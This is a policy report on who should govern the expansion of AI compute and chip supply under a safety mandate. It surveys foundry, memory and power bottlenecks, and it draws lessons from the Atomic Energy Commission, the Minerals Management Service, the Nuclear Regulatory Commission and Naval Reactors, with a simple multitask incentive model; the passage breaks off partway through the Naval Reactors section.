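# Institutional design for expanding AI compute and chip supply under a safety mandate

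## What is being expanded, who decides now, and what a safety mandate could mean

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in chips, in arithmetic operations or in the electrical power of the data centres that house the chips. Companies are adding compute very quickly, and governments want more of it in their own countries but worry about what the resulting AI systems might do. The problem of institutional design is to decide who should be responsible for building more data centres and making more chips when the expansion must also be safe, and what powers that person or body needs.

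Plans for expansion usually include a capacity target, which states an amount of output or installed capacity and a date for reaching it. A safety mandate is a duty to prevent specified harms. Combining the two is hard because no one controls the whole chain of factories and power plants that compute depends on, and because "safety" covers several largely unrelated duties.

### From chip design to electricity

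A firm such as Nvidia designs an AI processor and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory chips that supply the processor with data. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS. The finished packages go into servers in a data centre, which needs cooling, transformers and either a grid connection or its own generators.

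The scarcest stage limits the whole chain. Suppose that in some year foundries can make ten million processors, memory firms can supply HBM for seven million and utilities can power five million. Five million will run. An official who orders the foundries to double their output gets ten million more processors in a warehouse and no extra compute. (This is slightly too strict, since a shortage raises prices and draws in supply from other uses. But then some other industry goes short.)

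Several stages of chip production are short of capacity at once. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC lacked capacity in both packaging and its two most advanced manufacturing processes, with Nvidia and Apple holding the dominant share of that capacity. A packaging shortage can delay deliveries even when the chips are ready, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Customers must then wait or switch supplier, but Intel, which offers a competing process, is still preparing to scale up for customers' 2027 products.

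The memory shortage may last longest. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which includes HBM. Data centres will take roughly 70 percent of all memory output in 2026, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). HBM competes with other memory for the same wafers, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains, so using more wafers for AI leaves fewer for phones and cars. By June 2026 American carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers were pressing the Trump administration to act on the shortage.

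New plants will not relieve the memory shortage soon, since each costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start production. SK Hynix expects the shortage to persist through 2030 and has already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A memory maker has an interest in telling investors that its product will stay scarce, as TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* also cautions. But the signed contracts are harder to dismiss, and according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the company's new American and Korean plants will bring relief in late 2027 at the earliest.

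The power going to data centres has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, compared with 2 percent for American grid capacity, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden cited in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60 percent of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years developers are counting on.

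Some companies try to avoid relying on the grid by generating their own power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion to take over another firm's order for gas generators with up to 1.7 gigawatts of output, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. But generating equipment is also in short supply. World orders for gas turbines exceed 100 gigawatts, against annual production capacity of 60 to 70, and American buyers wait about six years for a new turbine, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI Boom Has Caused a Global Turbine Shortage*, which relays Bloomberg and Reuters. *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a study of 220 kinds of electrical component by the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found that off-grid sites escape some permit and connection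 delays but still depend on much of the same vulnerable equipment. In its scenarios, disruption to key generation components cuts the net grid-connected capacity available by 2030 by between 7 and 31 percent, depending heavily on which disruption is assumed.

### Who sets the numbers now

Companies now make most of the decisions about expanding AI compute and chip supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Most of the quarter's spending went to chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Bank of America's estimates for 2027 reach $1,163 billion, according to LaC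 News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

In early 2025 CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a study that OpenAI helped to fund, put the capital cost of data-centre expansion at about $2 trillion by 2030. At their 2026 rate, the four companies would spend that much in under three years. The study's forecast for chip production looks harder to beat. It required advanced chip production to grow by 72 to 96 percent every year from 2025 to 2030, and the study warned that even minor bottlenecks could cause shortages.

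The largest AI data centre in November 2026 is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. The rapid growth is less in doubt. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

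Chip makers decide on expansion in much the same way, based on customer demand. TSMC is spending $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on the company's third-quarter earnings call. On that call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced an additional plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in response to strong customer demand. He also said TSMC might use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but only if TSMC ran the plant.

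These plans tend to slip for physical or financial reasons, neither of which depends on what AI models do. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity to it. Investors also restrain spending. The four big spenders lost a combined $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the sell-off largely to worries about AI spending and its returns.

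Governments and local voters influence where companies build and how soon, though they do not set how many chips the world makes. The United States subsidises chip factories and has offered federal land for data centres. In early 2025 CSIS urged it to also use emergency powers to speed up permits for power lines and power plants. Export controls stop American companies from selling the most advanced chips to Chinese firms, but according to LaC News24 the rules do not block remote access to computing power. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power, and on 3 November 2026 local voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Governments can also attach conditions, which are duties a company accepts in return for money, land, permits or chips.

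### Why compute gives governments a grip on AI

The standard account of why a government might nevertheless work through compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their starting point is that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. They name four properties that follow from this or accompany it:

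- Detectability: large-scale training and use of AI takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- Excludability: a supplier can keep a particular user from getting chips, which is much harder to do with an algorithm.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify amounts of computing power.
- Concentration: a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

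With those properties, a government could see who is building large AI systems, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding compute. One mechanism that Sastry and colleagues list is changing the overall pace of AI progress, which is close to setting a capacity target that changes with safety findings. They were careful not to endorse the list, and they disagreed among themselves about which items were desirable.

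Two years on, the concentration argument has held up well, as the memory market shows. The other properties need some qualification. Outsiders can find a giant data centre from satellite pictures, but an error factor of 1.4 is far too large for verification, so precise counting probably needs the owner's cooperation or a legal duty to report. Exclusion is weaker when a company that cannot buy chips can rent them from abroad. And a chip count measures how much computing a site could do, not what the site is doing, since operators can divide a data centre among many users and tasks.

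Sastry and colleagues anticipated other limits. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute. People also have an incentive to evade controls, and the controls can threaten privacy or concentrate power in whoever runs them. The paper therefore recommends exempting small-scale computing.

### Three things people mean by safety

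A safety mandate could concern the plant and the people who live near it: fires, pollution, water, blackouts and electricity bills. People have good reason to complain about the bills. Arshad describes a *Nature Energy* study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, which found that data centres on four American grids paid 38 percent of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion. The costs fell hardest on lower-income and rural households.

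Security, by contrast, concerns harm from an intruder who steals a trained model, diverts chips or sabotages a site or its power supply. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the American power system (Executive Order 14421), and RAND notes that the order linked the danger to rising demand from AI and data centres.

Model safety means preventing harm from what an AI model can do or does. It can fail even when a data centre's infrastructure and security are sound. A data centre could run on its own generators, pay for every grid upgrade it causes, and pass every fire, noise and security inspection. Guards could check everyone at the gate, and nobody might ever have copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A paying customer could still ask the model to help break into a hospital's computers, and the model could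 give competent help.

A law that requires "safe" data centres may not apply to the models in them, so whoever drafts a safety mandate has to specify which harms it covers. The expertise the responsible body needs depends on those harms. Utility regulators, for example, know how to allocate grid costs but have no particular skill in testing whether a model will assist a hacker.

An official who wants to halt a dangerous model needs power over the data centre or the developer. Blocking a new chip plant would only reduce future chip supply, while the model kept running on existing chips. TSMC's additional Tainan plant, for example, should start volume production in the first half of 2028, so blocking it would not reduce supply until then.

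### Five questions for any arrangement

Stop authority is the power to halt or delay expansion or operation on safety grounds. Most of what distinguishes one institutional design from another comes out in the answers to five questions about targets, safety judgements and that power:

1. Who sets the capacity target?
2. Who judges safety, and in which of the three senses?
3. Who holds stop authority?
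4. What triggers it: a test result, an accident, a missed condition, or one person's discretion?
5. Who reviews the decision, whether it was to stop or to carry on?

The questions should be considered separately because an arrangement can address one well and another not at all. A body might have excellent safety testers but no power to delay anything. An executive might have the power to stop a project but also a deadline that gives them a strong reason not to use it.

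TSMC, SK Hynix and a few other manufacturers currently set the world's output of AI chips, according to orders, contracts and what they can build. Local voters and permit officials can stop a particular data centre, mostly over harms to the neighbourhood. No existing body, public or private, appears to set chip output according to findings on model safety, so no such finding triggers a slowdown at the factory and there is no decision for anyone to review. Because factories take so long to build, limiting chip output may be a poor way to respond to an emergency. It is a more plausible way to control the pace of expansion over several years, which orders and finance now determine.

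## The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service: one agency told to promote and to regulate

A government that wants to expand compute safely could give one agency a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to regulate its risks. The United States gave dual mandates to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), for nuclear power, and to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), for offshore oil and gas. Officials later broke up both agencies, partly because critics argued that promotion had crowded out safety. In 2026 the Trump administration reunited most of the offshore agency, and it is pressing the nuclear regulator to help its industry grow.

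### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five civilian commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of a government monopoly. The AEC owned the reactors and the fissile material, and most of its work went into weapons. In 1954 Congress replaced that law with one that let private companies own reactors under licence and required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors today, writes in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back a new industry.

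The two duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi 1, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it burned, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The commissioners issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports public, but left decisions on permits with the commissioners. Labour unions sued to stop the project, and the Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident injured no one.

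The commissioners therefore promoted construction, made the final decisions on safety and held stop authority, though no particular test result obliged them to use it. Courts could review their decisions but deferred to them on technical questions. In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the development programmes, but the staff and the general manager still reported to the same five commissioners.

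### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core cooling system has to flood the core with new water before the fuel melts. Early reactors were small enough that designers expected the containment building to hold a melted core. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of around 1,000 megawatts, and engineers could no longer guarantee that containment would hold. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that no one had tested at full scale.

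In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC contractors in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor's emergency cooling system, with a vessel about nine inches across and electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break instead of cooling the core. The AEC correctly pointed out that the model was a poor replica of a power reactor. But the AEC was licensing reactors based on computer programs that reactor makers used to show their cooling systems would work, and those programs had not predicted the result.

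In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that required reactor makers to show by calculation that, after a pipe break, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C). Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who analysed cooling systems on the AEC's own regulatory staff, had advised their superiors against relying on the calculations because the evidence behind them was too weak. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published similar criticisms that summer. The AEC agreed to hold a public hearing on the criteria.

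The hearing ran, with long breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The most damaging testimony came from scientists in the AEC's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory testified that he doubted the criteria and named about thirty colleagues who shared his doubts. Robert Gillette reported in *Science* in September 1972 that the AEC division responsible for both reactor development and safety research had starved research on water-reactor cooling while giving priority to the breeder reactor. Researchers complained to him that managers restricted what they could tell the regulatory staff. This is stronger evidence of the problem with the dual mandate than the argument over temperatures, because the people promoting reactors controlled the information that the people regulating them needed.

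The AEC made changes before Congress did. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the development division. That December the commissioners issued final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and capped how much of the fuel's metal casing could oxidise. Critics inside the laboratories still thought the calculations unreliable, and in September 1974 Carl Hocevar, who had written some of the computer programs in Idaho, resigned in public protest.

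Later experiments supported the AEC on the engineering. From 1978, researchers in Idaho cut off the coolant to a small working reactor. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. The dissenters were right that the AEC lacked good evidence in 1971, but that did not mean the cooling systems would have failed.

### The division of 1974

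The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. The NRC took over licensing and inspection, and reactor development and weapons production went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which Congress folded into the Department of Energy three years later. One reason for the reorganisation was that the cooling dispute had helped to discredit the AEC. Another was that President Nixon had wanted a single agency for energy research, which became more pressing after the oil embargo of 1973.

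The NRC opened in January 1975 with much of the AEC's regulatory staff. In March 1979 it used its stop authority to order five reactors to shut down because engineers had miscalculated how the pipes would withstand an earthquake. Two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. Congress had removed the duty to promote five years earlier, so changing an agency's legal duties evidently changes its staff's behavior only slowly, if at all.

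### Speeding up the nuclear regulator

The NRC has since faced the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in building reactors approves too few of them. In July 2024 President Biden signed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act. Section 501(a) gave the agency a year to add efficiency to its mission statement, along with a commitment not to limit civilian nuclear energy unnecessarily, according to an NRC staff paper. The NRC approved new wording in January 2025. In the old statement, it promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. Under the new one, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025).

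President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which the *Federal Register* published as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It set a capacity target for the country of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024, and listed AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply. It also declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which is close to the double task that Congress gave the AEC in 1954. (An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, and this one applies only as far as existing law allows.) Among other things, the order requires the NRC to:

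- decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, and on continued operation of an existing one within a year;
- enforce those deadlines through caps on the hourly fees it can recover from applicants;
- reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk;
- cut the work of the ACRS to the legal minimum, and reduce its own staff, though licensing teams may grow;
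- propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18, that is, by 23 November 2026.

The order's case against the NRC rests on a comparison of two periods. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. However, the NRC opened in 1975, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, while interest rates and construction costs rose. The comparison cannot separate the effect of an overcautious regulator from that of utilities that had stopped ordering.

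The NRC is behind schedule in rewriting its rules. The table compares the publication dates for proposals listed in March 2026 in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* with those later recorded in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Proposal planned, as of March 2026 | Proposal published | Final rule expected, as of September 2026 |
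|---|---|---|---|
| Microreactor licensing | 23 March | 1 May | 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 9 April | 7 July | 8 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 20 April | 16 July | 26 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 30 April | 15 July | 17 February 2027 |
| Security | 18 May | 26 June | 12 January 2027 |

All five proposals missed the nine-month limit, which fell in February 2026, and the NRC did not expect to finish any of the rules before the November deadline. In March it had still expected to publish 21 proposals by the end of July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, NRC chairman Ho Nieh was saying the work would continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

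Licensing has sped up. The NRC renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest such review, and gave TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). When reporters asked Nieh whether the country was on course for 400 gigawatts, he declined to forecast.

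Some of the new rules are now final. In October 2026 the NRC allowed applicants to reuse data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tested. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the change would bypass civilian oversight, and the NRC added wording to confirm that safety standards stay the same (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). A rule of 3 November sets strict timetables for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. The NRC dropped its plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue their full case before it agreed to hear them (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

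The change to the ACRS may matter more in the long run. A rule published on 17 November will end the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, its automatic role in licence renewals and its right to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Congress wrote the committee into law after the Fermi dispute as a check on commissioners who were also promoting reactors. The NRC is narrowing that check at a time when the president wants the agency to help the industry grow.

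The NRC can still refuse a licence, and so far neither the order nor the new rules have changed the legal safety standard. But the agency may have fewer people able to spot a reason to refuse. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, FedScoop reports.

### How rewards for capacity can crowd out safety

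The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An overseer wants someone to do several tasks but can reward only what is observable. If the tasks compete for attention, a stronger reward for an easily measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

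In a simple version, an agency chooses how much effort *a* to put into capacity and how much effort *s* to put into safety. Its cost is

½(a² + s²) + γas

where γ measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. Its reward is αa + βs. An agency does not literally earn commissions, so α and β stand for whatever its leaders care about: budgets, promotions, praise from the president, staying out of trouble with Congress.

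The agency adds effort on each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

α = a + γs  
β = s + γa

Solving the pair gives

s = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²)  
a = (α − γβ)/(1 − γ²)

Suppose that γ = 0.5, the reward for safety, β, is 0.6, and the reward for capacity, α, is 1. Then capacity effort, a, is 0.93 and safety effort, s, is 0.13. If a new administration wants faster construction and raises α to 1.2, capacity effort rises to 1.2 and safety effort falls to zero, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed and nobody has ordered the agency to neglect safety. To keep safety effort at 0.13, the administration would have had to raise β to 0.7 at the same time.

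Giving the two tasks to separate agencies removes the interference. An agency that does only safety work has a cost of ½s², so it chooses s = β = 0.6 no matter how strongly the government rewards capacity. But its effort still depends on how much its overseers care about safety. If β drops to 0.1, the separate agency chooses s = 0.1, which is less than the combined agency chose when β was 0.6 and α was 1.

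The example needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for a public agency:

- The tasks must compete, so that γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is negative, each task makes the other easier and a higher α *raises* safety effort. This is plausible where an accident would halt production.
- One decision-maker must divide effort between the tasks. If inspectors have their own budget and managers, the agency cannot easily move their time to licensing.
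- Staff must respond only to rewards. An engineer who would lose sleep over a bad weld will put in some safety effort even when β is zero.
- The overseers must be able to observe safety effort well enough to reward it. Often they see only accidents, which are rare and depend partly on luck.

In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, measurements are noisy, the agent dislikes risk, and the overseer chooses the rewards. When the overseer cannot measure one of the competing tasks, the best policy may be a flat salary with no bonus for the measurable one, provided that the agent will do some of the unmeasured work anyway. The overseer could also group the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure tasks into another with weak ones. A government that wants a combined agency for compute should therefore be wary of tying the careers of the agency's leaders to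 a gigawatt target.

The fee caps in Executive Order 14300 are an unusually literal example of α. The NRC loses income when a review overruns its deadline, but the order sets no comparable penalty for a review that misses a hazard. The older system was also biased, because hourly fees brought in more money when reviews took longer.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 to manage energy and minerals in federal waters. MMS leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on what they produced and enforced safety rules on their rigs. The Interior Secretary set the pace of expansion through five-year leasing programmes. MMS inspectors could shut down equipment or a whole platform if they found a violation.

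Revenue was easy to measure, and MMS collected about $23 billion in 2008. The agency gave safety much less attention, with about 55 inspectors in 2010 for some 3,000 production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April that year, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Hours earlier, the crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. MMS had no rule requiring the test or specifying how to interpret it.

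The halt to drilling came from above the agency. In response to the disaster, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling at the end of May. A federal judge blocked it within weeks, in June. Salazar issued a revised version in July and lifted it in October.

Salazar also ordered the division of MMS in May 2010, well before the presidential commission on the spill reported in January 2011. The commission agreed with him that MMS had favoured revenue and development over safety, and it wanted more separation than he had ordered. It recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department whose head would serve a fixed term. By October 2011 the department had three successor bodies:

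- the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, for leasing and environmental review;
- the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, for safety rules and inspections;
- the Office of Natural Resources Revenue, for royalties.

The leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary, and neither director had a fixed term.

The commission reported that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had set up a separate safety authority in 2004. But both countries also required operators to make the case that their platforms were safe, while MMS relied mainly on detailed rules and checklists. The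 gap in death rates could reflect this difference in how they regulated as much as the separation of agencies.

### Carrigan's evidence

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public administration, examined the case against dual mandates in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He compared federal agencies' scores on the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which White House budget officials used to grade government programmes under President George W. Bush. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored worse on average than agencies that specialised.

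That gives the critics limited support. The scores measured how well a programme's planning, management and reported results satisfied budget officials, not how many accidents it prevented. Congress also does not assign mandates at random. It may give one agency several jobs because they are difficult and hard to separate, and an agency with such work might score badly under any structure.

Carrigan's detailed study of MMS weakens the popular explanation of Deepwater Horizon. MMS had kept royalty collection in a different division from offshore leasing and safety, with its own managers, mostly near Denver. An official in the Gulf did not choose each morning between inspecting a rig and collecting a payment, as the multitask model would need. The agency's most notorious scandal also fits the explanation badly. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that royalty staff had taken gifts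 from oil companies and had sexual relationships with their employees, but these people did not inspect rigs. (Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, turned out to have accepted hunting trips and sports tickets, so the safety side was not clean either.)

Carrigan sees politics as the larger cause. Voters wanted cheap fuel, and presidents and members of Congress from both parties supported more drilling. Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama announced plans to open new waters to oil companies. In the model's terms, the problem was a low β more than a high α, and a separate safety bureau would have answered to the same politicians.

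Carrigan's argument is strongest against the claim that collecting royalties corrupted safety regulation. It is weaker for leasing and safety, which did share a division and whose managers could plausibly have traded one against the other. Carrigan also stresses that when two jobs depend on each other, officials in separate agencies may fail to share information or may issue contradictory instructions. He thinks a government should sometimes accept somewhat worse performance on each job in return for better coordination.

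### The offshore bureaus recombined

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps royalty collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. On combining leasing and safety, it argues that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced the disaster mainly to company mistakes, and that the safety rules written since then remain in force. The merged bureau should save money on duplicate managers and computer systems.

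The first argument is weaker than it looks. Companies did make the fatal mistakes, but a safety regulator's job is to catch such mistakes. *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining* reports that federal investigations found the old agency too close to the industry and its structure tilted towards development over safety. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental group NRDC, cites the presidential commission for the same point. Carrigan's research would have supported the department's case better than its own reading of the inquiries did.

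The efficiency argument is stronger. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, Erik Milito, head of the National Ocean Industries Association, says that two agencies applying the same law can produce inconsistencies and delays. He is describing Carrigan's coordination cost on behalf of the companies that bear it. Those companies also stand to gain from a less demanding regulator, so their support for the merger does not show which effect will be larger.

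Much depends on how the merged agency organises its inspectors. The order gives the agency's director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. It also requires the agency to take steps to expand the inspection programme and report on them within a year. But the acting director, Matthew Giacona, is also the acting head of the old leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. Both former bureaus had lost scores of employees by April, according to *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), and the new agency will oversee a larger leasing programme. Each inspector's time will be scarcer, and the multitask model predicts that safety loses out under that condition.

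Stevenson (2026) writes in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate whether the merger would do so, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), posted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Accident figures will not settle the question soon, because blowouts as large as the one in 2010 are so rare that even a badly structured agency could go decades without one.

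### When to separate, and what else to try

The AEC's history supports separating promotion from regulation most strongly where the promoting side controls what the regulator can find out. A combined agency for compute would have the same problem if the office that built data centres also funded the research on whether the models in them were dangerous. A separate regulator could at least commission its own tests and publish the results. Separation also makes disagreements visible, because two agencies have to argue in writing. When one director weighs capacity against safety in private, outsiders may never learn that an inspector objected.

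A separate regulator, however, can lose touch with the technology. Most of the people who understood emergency cooling in 1971 worked for the AEC's laboratories, and after 1974 those laboratories belonged to the development agency. Congress partly solved this by giving the NRC its own research office, which hires the laboratories for particular studies. An agency with a dual mandate can also maintain safety. The US Navy's reactor programme both builds and regulates reactors, and it has a strong safety record.

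In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber considered a middle course. He was writing mainly about agencies that manage public land, such as the Forest Service, which has to supply timber and protect wildlife. Like Holmström and Milgrom, he expected such an agency to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with its easily measured ones. But he doubted that splitting an agency would end the conflict, because someone above the new agencies would still have to settle the trade-off between timber and wildlife, perhaps with less knowledge of the forest.

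Biber looked instead at how an outside agency could monitor one that has several goals. In the weaker form, the outside agency has a right to comment. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reviews other agencies' environmental impact statements and can criticise them publicly, but it cannot normally stop the project. The stronger form is close to a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency must consult wildlife officials before it approves a project that may harm a protected species, and if they find that the project would jeopardise the species, the agency usually has to change the plan.

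For compute, this would mean that a capacity agency handles construction but needs a safety finding from a separate body before a large site opens. It is hard to decide how much power that finding should have. A capacity agency with a deadline can ignore a finding that is only advice, as the AEC did with the Fermi reactor. But a safety body with a veto and no stake in the benefits may block too much, and its political overseers may then press it to approve more, as presidents and Congress have done with the NRC. A fixed term for its head, public findings and a legal standard that an executive order cannot alter would all make that pressure harder to apply. The number of inspectors would still depend on the budget that the same overseers approve each year.

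## Naval Reactors and Operation Warp Speed: two ways to combine deadlines with safety

The US Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, is an exception to the case for separating promotion from regulation. A single director is responsible for supplying reactors to American submarines and aircraft carriers and for deciding whether those reactors are safe. Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, separated the two jobs. A coordinating team sped up production, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether to authorise the vaccines.

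Both programmes largely achieved their goals, but each had an advantage that an AI programme may lack. Engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail, and the FDA and the vaccine makers agreed in advance on what would count as a successful trial.

### One director for the Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover started the programme in the late 1940s and ran it for more than thirty years. When he left in early 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve what Rickover had built. Under the order, whose text is on the website of the Reagan Library (1982), Naval Reactors consists of two offices, one in the Navy and one in the Department of Energy, and the same person must head both. The director:

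- needs a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or an officer;
- serves for eight years, unless the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy agree to shorten or extend the term;
- reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and through an assistant secretary to the Secretary of Energy, with direct access to both Secretaries;
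- controls the work from research and design through construction, operation and refuelling to final disposal;
- writes and enforces the rules that protect crews, workers and the public from radiation;
- has a say in who runs the reactors and how they train.

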